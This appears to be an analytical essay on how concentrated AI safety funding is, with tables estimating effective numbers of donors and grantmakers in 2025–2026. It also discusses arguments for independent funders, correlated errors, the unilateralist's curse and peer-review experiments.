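People who compile lists of funders probably know those in their own circle best and can easily overlook a conventional foundation like Packard. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page records $450,000 over two years for talks about AI risk between scientists from different countries. An older tally, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, covered only the field's main funds and left out academic grants, individual donors and spending by AI companies.

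Manifund's other attempt to count the field is Trace, a database of individual grants that it launched in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* gives a total of $2.8 billion from over 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients. By November the total was $3.5 billion from over 800 funders, including grants from earlier years. The number of funders is a misleading guide to how widely the money is spread. Trace also draws on records from both donors and grantmakers, and some of these overlap, such as Tallinn's list of donations and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations.

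Trace is a weak check on the table because Manifund compiled both and took Coefficient's figures from the same public lists, but it is still useful where the two disagree. For Zhang's fund, Trace estimates $25 million in 2026, while the table has $40 million, based on private communications. Manifund warns that Trace's totals for funders that don't report their donations are best guesses, and that AI assigned most of the labels showing which cause a grant supports.

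### The same money by donor

Public records allow a rough version of the table by donor. Two of the changes come from Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and gave through Lightcone Commons. For Lightcone Commons, the table uses the tentative July pledges of $10 million from Tallinn and $5 million from Moskovitz, and doesn't assign the rest of that round to any donor.

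| Source of the money | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 359–409 | 1,034 |
| Other donors through Coefficient | 0–50 | not included |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview's donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis's donors | not given | 100 |
| Tallinn | 35 | 44 |
| Donors to Zhang's fund | 15 | 40 |
| Other donors on Lightcone Commons | 0 | 30 |
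| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Jan Beckers, through the GTR fund | not given | 10 |
| Donors to BlueDot, Manifund and EA Funds | 7 | 23 |

Longview's donors are largely unnamed, so its $200 million could have come from a single person, from a large number of small donors, or from anything in between. Applying the two extremes to the other unnamed groups as well gives an effective number of donors between 1.85 and 2.4 for 2025. For 2026 the range is only 2.9 to 3.0, counting Astralis's "well over a dozen" donors as separate people in both cases. When one couple supplies more than half the money, the identities of the smaller donors barely affect the result, unless the couple also gave some of the unnamed money. If they had supplied all of Longview's $200 million, which nothing suggests, the 2026 figure would fall to about 2.1.

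Money from other donors who follow Coefficient's advice could matter more. Manifund took its $1 billion figure for Coefficient from Muehlhauser's post, which gives that as the amount expected from Good Ventures alone, "plus more" from dozens of other funders. If 30 of those funders together gave another $300 million on Coefficient's advice, the effective number of donors would rise to 4.0, while the effective number of deciders would fall to 2.5.

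Without that extra money, both numbers are about 3.0, mainly because the largest donor sends nearly all its money through the largest decider. Donors and deciders still differ in some of the smaller flows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round grew to $63.1 million in 2026, of which Tallinn supplied $34.1 million, almost exactly what the panel had recommended for him in 2025. The growth came from Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, who supplied the other $29 million, but recommenders outside Coefficient influenced how he spent it. Even so, the effective number of deciders for the couple's AI money is only about 1.07.

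### What counts as one decider

The effective number of deciders depends mostly on how many deciders Coefficient contains. Coefficient's 54 percent share squared is 0.29, and the squared shares of all thirteen funders add up to 0.33, which gives an effective number of 3.0. If Coefficient contained three equal and independent teams, each directing 18 percent of the field's money, their squared shares would add up to 0.10 instead of 0.29, and the effective number would rise to 7.4.

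| How to count deciders in 2026 | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Coefficient and Longview make identical judgements and count as one | 2.2 |
| Each of the thirteen funders is one decider | 3.0 |
| Twelve recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons each decide an equal share | 3.0 |
| Coefficient is three equal, independent teams | 7.4 |
| Coefficient is 43 equal, independent grantmakers | 22 |

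Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grantmaking teams. The last row would be right only if each of these people could fund what the others rejected. The teams share one leader and mostly cover different subjects, so the figure for an applicant is much closer to 3.0 than to 7.4 or 22.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons made the most effort to involve many people, but counting all 27 of their recommenders and evaluators separately raises the effective number only from 3.03 to 3.05. The change is small because the measure is weighted by dollars and the two funds direct only about 6 percent of the money. They may still matter a great deal to an unusual project that needs $200,000.

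### Small applicants and large ones

Weighted by dollars, a $160 million grant counts as much as 16,000 grants of $10,000. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is larger than the combined 2026 figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and Zhang's fund. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, totaling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200.

Counting grants instead of dollars makes the field look less concentrated. Manifund reports 2025 grant counts for five active funders: 232 for Coefficient, 144 for Manifund, 88 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 27 for Schmidt Sciences and 20 for the Long-Term Future Fund. The effective number of funders among these five is 3.1 by grants and 1.3 by dollars. There are several plausible funders for a $10,000 research project but perhaps only one or two for a $50 million request.

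Six of the thirteen funders take general applications. Together they account for $142 million, or 8 percent, of the 2026 funding, and their effective number is also about 3.1. These figures understate applicants' options, because Coefficient runs open calls for several kinds of work, including Project Tailwind for people who want to found organisations.

In September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. BlueDot's staff now choose who gets this money, which adds a grantmaker to the field but not a donor. BlueDot can disagree with Coefficient about an applicant, but disagreeing about the programme's purpose would be harder if it wants Coefficient to renew the grant.

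### Money per staff member

On the 2026 estimates, the OpenAI Foundation would give $83 million per staff member, more than six times Coefficient's $13 million. But its staff count of three covers only the publicly named members of its AI resilience team, which was still hiring. Manifund's count of 75 for Coefficient includes a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff. Counting only the 43 people on the AI teams raises Coefficient's figure to $23 million.

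How much a funder grants per staff member depends mostly on how it works. A few people can give away a lot quickly by making very large grants, renewing old ones or using outside reviewers, but not by recruiting founders. A high ratio is therefore poor evidence that a funder is careless or overworked.

In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, questioned whether grantmakers are scarce. He assumed that about 50 people make AI safety grants full-time and 1,400 work in the field, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and thought a grantmaker could handle more. A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced because some people would count nearly everyone alive in that group.

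If 50 people choose the grants, each would direct an average of $37 million in 2026. Many of these people work together at Coefficient, so the field has fewer than 50 independent judgements.

Staff counts also leave out many people who make funding decisions. Ten people work for the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, but twelve part-time recommenders evaluate the applications. Lightcone Commons has two staff and fifteen evaluators. The table lists two staff for Manifund, which has had 22 regrantors who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. A regrantor who works one day a month but can fund a project that everyone else rejected adds more independent decision-making than another full-time employee whose manager must approve each grant.

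### What funders could publish

Knowing who can approve or refuse a grant, and how often each of them does, would help more than better estimates of the dollar totals. Who holds these powers is hard to work out from outside, and a list of recommenders and their totals would not show it, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round illustrates. The company that runs the process admitted that it had not facilitated some grants that evaluators recommended. It had also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It first wrongly described them as a panel that could approve or veto grants, and later explained that their advice was not binding. After the results came out, the funders refused to pay the rest of one recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements.

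Records of rejected applications would show how often funders disagree. The Long-Term Future Fund once published part of this information. In the report *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote that the fund had accepted 37.4 percent of applications, or 50 percent of those that passed the first screening. These rates do not show whether other funders supported the applicants the fund rejected.

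Lightcone Commons could help show how independently funders make decisions, because it imports applications from several other funders. With the applicants' permission, it could match the funders' decisions and publish them without names. Suppose two funders each accept 20 percent of the same 100 proposals. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both accept about four of the same proposals. If they accepted 18 of the same proposals, an applicant would gain little from having two places to apply. Some of that agreement would come from both funders recognising good proposals, so someone would also have to track how rejected projects that found money elsewhere turned out.

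Without naming their clients, Longview and Coefficient could also each publish how many AI safety donors they advise, the largest donor's share of the money, and how often donors decline a recommendation. They could ask how many of these donors take advice from both. Knowing how often donors decline would help readers judge whether Longview's $200 million belongs in one row of the table or in many.

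## Whether more donors or more independent grantmakers would widen the field

In July 2026 the donor adviser Jack Lewars asked his readers to imagine 2027 with either one Coefficient Giving at twice its present size or two Coefficient Givings, each at the present size. Grantees would receive the same total either way, and Lewars would choose to have two.

### Lewars's case for a second Coefficient

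Lewars first describes how much grantees depend on one organisation. A single programme officer, deciding under uncertainty, can more or less determine whether a group survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" A group that plans around the answer may never propose work it expects Coefficient to dislike.

He also worries about blind spots, because even excellent grantmakers have biases and limited time. He thinks several smart people will make up for each other's mistakes better in separate organisations than in one office. A scandal or a loss of assets at a dominant funder would also hurt most of its field at once.

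He also complains that one funder is unlikely to be good at making both $100 million grants and $100,000 seed grants, because they need different timetables, checks and attitudes to risk. His other complaint is that a dominant funder influences which causes and organisations anyone evaluates at all, because smaller funders usually follow its lead.

If Coefficient gained more donors, its grantees would depend less on one fortune, but the blind spots, the poor fit and the control over what gets evaluated would remain. If Good Ventures also funded a second Coefficient, applicants would gain a second opinion, but both organisations would still rely on one couple. Lewars wants new donors to pay for the second Coefficient, out of a potential AI windfall of $37 billion or more. He thinks only the AI companies' co-founders, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (which elects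 most of Anthropic's board) could match Good Ventures' resources. He also suggests that anyone planning to give more than $100 million consider starting or backing a new organisation, ideally with a few other donors giving similar amounts.

He lists several objections himself. New organisations would probably poach senior grantmakers from existing ones, and their grants would be worse at first. Running two organisations costs more than running one, and two funders may each make a large grant to the same group. Another objection is that new foundations would all hire like-minded people, and he replies that they could recruit from the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Those professionals are better suited to global health than to AI safety, where most would have to learn a technical field. He is most concerned that having more funders makes it more likely that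 one of them will back something harmful.

Lewars tells readers to discount his argument because his advisory firm and the small global health fund he manages would both benefit if donors spread their money around. One of his supporting claims looks weak for AI. He doubts that any large funder can more than double its giving in a year, but Coefficient's AI grants are on course to nearly triple in 2026.

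### Grantmakers who make the same mistakes

A second Coefficient would be worth less than a full second opinion if its staff tended to make the same mistakes as the first. The formula that converts donors with linked fortunes into a smaller number of unrelated ones also works for grantmakers:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

N is now the number of grantmakers, and r is the average correlation between their errors instead of their fortunes.

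The formula comes from averaging the grantmakers' estimates. Suppose each grantmaker's estimate of a project's value contains a random error with variance σ². If the errors are uncorrelated, the average of M estimates has an error variance of σ²/M. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the average of N estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Setting the two variances equal and solving for M gives the number of grantmakers with uncorrelated errors whose average would be as accurate as that of the N grantmakers with correlated errors.

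| Correlation between errors | 2 grantmakers | 5 grantmakers | 12 grantmakers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between grantmakers' errors is 0.5, twelve grantmakers are only as informative as about 1.8 independent ones, so a donor would do better to average the opinions of two people whose errors were unrelated. Hiring a thousand more grantmakers with the same correlation would not bring the number above 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) established in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones.

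Nobody appears to have measured r for AI safety funders, but research on other grants suggests roughly what it might be for people who work separately. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same application ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. Some of this agreement must have come from both reviewers recognising a good or bad proposal, so the correlation between their mistakes was probably lower. Even at 0.29, twelve such reviewers would count as 2.9 independent ones. AI safety grantmakers may well have a higher r, because they discuss applicants with each other and often know who else has turned a project down.

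A single approver raises r more than anything else. If one director has to sign every grant, applicants never benefit from the staff's disagreements. Shared training and a single hiring pool probably raise it too, because people learn what good work looks like from the same teachers. Varying the staff's age or gender may not help much. In the Norwegian data, same-gender groups of reviewers disagreed only about 2 percent less than evenly mixed ones, and differences in age mattered about as little. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15 percent more than the others, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The researchers suggest that experts may notice more issues on which informed people can differ.

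Every funder should know if a group misused its last grant, even though they will then all reject it. But funders who copy each other's rejections also copy the mistakes. They could partly avoid this by recording their own decisions before they discuss them with each other.

Mowshowitz expects that newly rich donors will, by default, give much of their money to cautious regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes" and miss small or strange opportunities. He is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, which competes with those organisations. His prediction is plausible if the organisations hire from the same pool of people and share their assessments, but confirming it would require comparing their decisions.

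### How many people have to say yes

Averaging several opinions helps a donor, but an applicant may need only one funder to say yes. Suppose each grantmaker accepts a good but unusual project with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A single grantmaker rejects it 60 percent of the time, but the chance that five all reject it is only 0.6⁵, or 8 percent. Now suppose each accepts a harmful project with probability 0.1, also independently. With five grantmakers, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

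Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which several people can each approve it alone. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. A later paper, Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), adds committees, in which a project needs a certain number of votes, and weighs the benefit of extra evaluations against their cost. With the probabilities above, the arrangements compare as follows:

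| Who has to approve | Good but unusual project gets funded | Harmful project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One grantmaker | 40% | 10% |
| Two grantmakers in succession | 16% | 1% |
| Either of two organisations, each with two in succession | 29% | 2% |
| Any one of five grantmakers | 92% | 41% |
| Any two of five | 66% | 8% |
| Any three of five | 32% | 1% |
| All five | 1% | almost never |

Requiring any two of five to agree beats relying on one grantmaker on both counts, though it takes five evaluations instead of one.

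Coefficient is closest to the second row, since a typical grant there needs approval from its investigator and one other person. On these figures, adding a second organisation with the same procedure would nearly double a good project's chances, from 16 to 29 percent, while a harmful project's chances would rise only from 1 to 2 percent. That supports Lewars. But the person who signs off at Coefficient relies on the investigator's account, so the two judgements are not independent, and so a harmful project probably has a better chance than the table shows.

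Each additional grantmaker who can act alone adds less good than the last, and more harm relative to that good. The second raises the good project's chance of being funded by 24 percentage points and the harmful one's by 9. The fifth raises them by about 5 and 7 points. If good and harmful proposals were equally common and equally important, a fifth grantmaker would make things worse. In practice, most of the weak proposals that funders see are probably useless rather than harmful, so the case for extra grantmakers is stronger.

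Correlated judgement reduces both effects. Suppose the five funders all make the same decision half the time and otherwise decide independently, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The good project is funded 66 percent of the time instead of 92 percent, and the harmful one 25 percent instead of 41 percent. Like-minded funders are safer than independent ones because they give unusual projects fewer separate chances of being funded.

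### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the danger that Zach saw in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's turn-taking the "unilateralist's curse". In their model, N well-meaning agents each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if their own estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful, and each agent has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that someone goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but only one had to think it was a good idea, and in 1859 Thomas Austin brought over a dozen or two.

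The curse also works in reverse. If every member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group rejects too many good projects. The last row of the table shows this for a fund in which everyone has a veto.

To counter both dangers, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People in this position should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the group no longer errs in one direction on average. They suggest three ways to do this:

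- The agents can share their evidence and reasoning, although this takes time and may not end the disagreement.
- Each agent can allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, while each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for one above 1.
- Agents can defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote even when they still disagree with it.

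A funder can use the second method without contacting anyone, by asking why no one else has paid for a project. But if every funder becomes more demanding because the others exist, an unusual project benefits less from having many funders to approach.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to the paper, points out that the result depends on agents acting naively on their own impressions. A rational agent would notice that their choice matters only if everyone else has declined, and take that as evidence against going ahead. The reply finds that such agents still make many mistakes and that a majority vote would reduce them much faster. If 15 people each independently judge projects correctly 75 percent of the time, the majority is wrong less than 2 percent of the time. However, majority voting works only for projects that most people judge correctly. In the example above, each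 grantmaker recognises the good but unusual project only 40 percent of the time, so a majority of five would reject it about two-thirds of the time.

Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people acting alone have often done a lot of good, and notes the original paper's concession that the curse may have been a net benefit. This matters for AI safety because the field began as an unusual idea that few funders took seriously.

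Lewars responds to the unilateralist's curse by arguing for a handful of large, professional funders. He expects fewer than fifteen of comparable size and thinks that funders who compare notes are not really acting alone, whereas a single dominant funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. But if fifteen funders each independently had a 10 percent chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one did so would be 79 percent. At 1 percent each, it would be 14 percent. Lewars's argument therefore depends on the funders being careful or actually talking to each other.

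Funders can also let some people approve grants and others block harmful ones, as the FTX Future Fund did when its staff screened grants that regrantors had chosen. Suppose any one of five grantmakers can approve a project, and a screener blocks 80 percent of the harmful projects but also 5 percent of the good ones. The good project then gets funded 88 percent of the time and the harmful one 8 percent. This is better than requiring two of the five to agree, as long as the screener rejects projects only for being harmful and not for being odd.

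### Avin's model of a central funder

Funding decisions also affect what researchers propose next. Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, a paper published in 2017, simulated this with a grid in which each square is a possible research project. Neighbouring squares are similar projects, and the height of a square shows how valuable its results would be. Scientists work on grants lasting two to seven years, then try to move to the most valuable square next to them. When their grants end, they compete for new ones with newcomers, who start at random points on the grid. One central funder chooses among them for 50 simulated years, using one of five rules:

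- It funds the projects that really are the best, which no actual funder could do.
- It funds the best projects among those similar enough to past work for reviewers to judge. This represents peer review.
- It chooses at random.
- It keeps funding the same people.
- It gives half its grants to the best familiar projects and half to random unfamiliar ones, a rule Avin calls triage.

The choice of rule made a large difference on grids of at least 100 by 100 squares, and random selection did much better than peer review on the larger ones. Finished projects lose their value in the model. In the fuller version, a major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and opens up a new area. Peer review kept scientists close to familiar projects, where there was less left to find. On large grids, random selection and triage did about as well as the funder who knew which projects were best.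 Peer review improved when reviewers could judge less familiar projects, but triage still did somewhat better when reviewers could see four or five squares away instead of two.

Avin justifies making reviewers so short-sighted by citing an earlier experiment. Proposals in it scored best when about half of their key terms were new to the literature, and much worse when over 70 percent were. If AI safety grantmakers react the same way, the most original proposals will do badly with all of them.

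The model never has more than one funder, so we cannot use it to test whether two are better. It suggests that a dominant funder could widen the field on its own by reserving money for unfamiliar proposals. More funders would presumably help if they could judge different parts of the grid, but not if they all understood the same areas.

Like the large grids, AI safety has many possible projects and little agreement about which will work. The model fits less well in other ways. None of its projects has a negative value, so choosing at random can waste money but cannot cause harm. Real projects might. The model's funder only picks from proposals, whereas Coefficient's staff also recruit people to work on neglected problems. Many people in the field also expect transformative AI within a decade, which leaves much less than 50 years for exploration to pay off. Avin warns against basing policy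 on a single idealised model.

### Whether separate panels choose different projects

In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, put 140 interdisciplinary research proposals through two selection processes. In one, the foundation's staff removed about half of the proposals and eight panellists judged the rest. In the other, 323 applicants scored each other's proposals, and each proposal received about ten reviews. According to *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026), the panel chose 11 projects and the applicants chose 10, with only three in common. Together they recommended 18 projects, compared with the 10 or 11 that either group chose alone.

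The two groups disagreed less than this suggests. Eight of the applicants' ten choices had reached the panel's final discussion, so both groups thought those proposals were promising. Chance also played a large part. When Butters and colleagues repeatedly resampled the applicants' reviews, on average only about 5.5 of the ten projects won again, so repeating the same process would have replaced nearly half of the winners. The two sets of winners covered about the same number of disciplines. The trial did not test which set was better.

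NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has run similar experiments on papers. In 2014 its organisers split the reviewers, mainly at random, into two committees and sent both of them 170 of the 1,678 submissions, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison, or 26 percent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports a repeat in 2021. If the conference had accepted only the papers chosen for talks and other special attention, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

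NeurIPS is the closest of these cases to technical AI safety. Its committees came from one pool of reviewers, so people with similar training can evidently disagree about the same paper. An applicant would therefore gain something from a second grantmaker like Coefficient, even if it hired the same kind of people. But random disagreement only gives each project another chance. It does little for a type of work that the whole pool undervalues, and people who want a wider field care most about that work.

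Other studies find more agreement. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes an Australian trial in which two simplified panels agreed with the official process on 72 to 74 percent of decisions. But shared rejections count as agreement, so even two processes that each accepted a fifth of proposals at random would agree 68 percent of the time. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research fellowships, found high agreement among reviewers even before they discussed the proposals. It also cites earlier research in which panel discussions reduced disagreement without making the final scores more reliable. Funders who discuss proposals with each other may likewise agree more without choosing better.

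*What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that, in a randomised trial in Australia, having two independent panels score applications for early-career fellowships made funding decisions more reliable. Using two panels also led reviewers to put less weight on applicants' track records, which could help newcomers.

All of these experiments compare groups judging the same submissions for one institution. Separate AI safety funders have their own money, strategies and theories of what could go wrong, so they might disagree more than two panels do. But they also exchange more information than most of these reviewers, which tends to make them agree more.

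### The case for concentrated decisions

One experienced team can know more about grantees than several new ones, avoid funding the same work twice, and reject a harmful project without another grantmaker funding it instead. Suppose an expert accepts 60 percent of good but unusual projects and 2 percent of harmful ones, while five less experienced grantmakers, each deciding alone, would between them fund 92 percent of the good ones and 41 percent of the harmful ones. If one harmful project could undo the benefits of several good ones, the expert is the better choice.

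A single decision-maker can also plan the whole portfolio. Ten separate funders might each choose the most promising organisations and end up supporting the same few, while one funder could see the gaps they left and fill them. Donors can avoid some double funding without merging their decisions, as they do when they split costs on Lightcone Commons, but agreeing on which gaps matter is harder.

Research on reviewers gives less support to the idea that a few experts can identify the best projects. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 independent reviewers per application for the average score to meet the usual standard for good reliability. Coefficient's investigators spend far longer on each applicant than most reviewers do, which should help, but in Norway, reviewers who had to examine applications in depth disagreed only about 6 percent less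 than the others.

Concentration also makes a field depend heavily on who is in charge. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models how organisations appoint managers and finds that managers' quality varies more over time when appointments are centralised. A very good leader improves the choice of managers throughout a centralised system, and a poor one presumably worsens it. People who admire Coefficient's current leaders therefore also have reason to consider who might replace them.

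### The case for starting with donors

Grantmakers can fund only what their donors allow. A donor can withdraw, replace the staff or rule out whole kinds of work. Five regrantors with the same donor may therefore give an unusual project five chances at funding, but no chance to a project in a category the donor has ruled out. A second donor with different limits could fund that category, even if both donors used the same adviser.

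Warren Buffett let the Gates Foundation choose grants with his money for about two decades while keeping the power to stop giving. In 2006 he pledged most of his giving to the foundation instead of setting up a similar organisation of his own. He later left it out of his estate plans and, in 2026, out of his mid-year gifts for the first time. Lewars does not claim that worries about concentration were the main reason.

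Seeking more donors first makes most sense when a whole cause could lose its funding, as with research on digital minds after Good Ventures withdrew. It helps less when an adviser misjudges a project that the donor would have been happy to fund, because every donor who shares that adviser will miss the project too.

### What each view predicts

The three views make different predictions about the range of work that gets funded:

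| What matters most | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Independent grantmakers | Separate grantmakers fund different projects, including good ones that others missed | Panels outside AI safety often choose different projects, but the trials did not show that the extra projects were good |
| Concentrated expertise | Projects that experienced staff reject do worse, on average, when someone else funds them | Nobody appears to have checked this in AI safety |
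| Donors' limits | The range of work changes when a donor's limits change, even if the staff stay the same | This happened when Good Ventures stopped funding digital minds and later returned |

The evidence about donors' limits is the most direct, although it comes mainly from one couple. Research on science funding casts some doubt on the prediction about expertise. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a recent literature review that found peer review to be "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". But peer reviewers usually judge a written proposal and do not follow a grantee for years, as Coefficient's staff do.

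The best example of independent grantmakers widening the field is still the technical research that JueYan Zhang's fund supported while Coefficient was slow to act. Coefficient has since greatly expanded its own technical grants, which suggests that its staff came to share Zhang's view that the area deserved more money. But we can't tell from one case where the smaller funder was right how often smaller funders back work that Coefficient was right not to fund.
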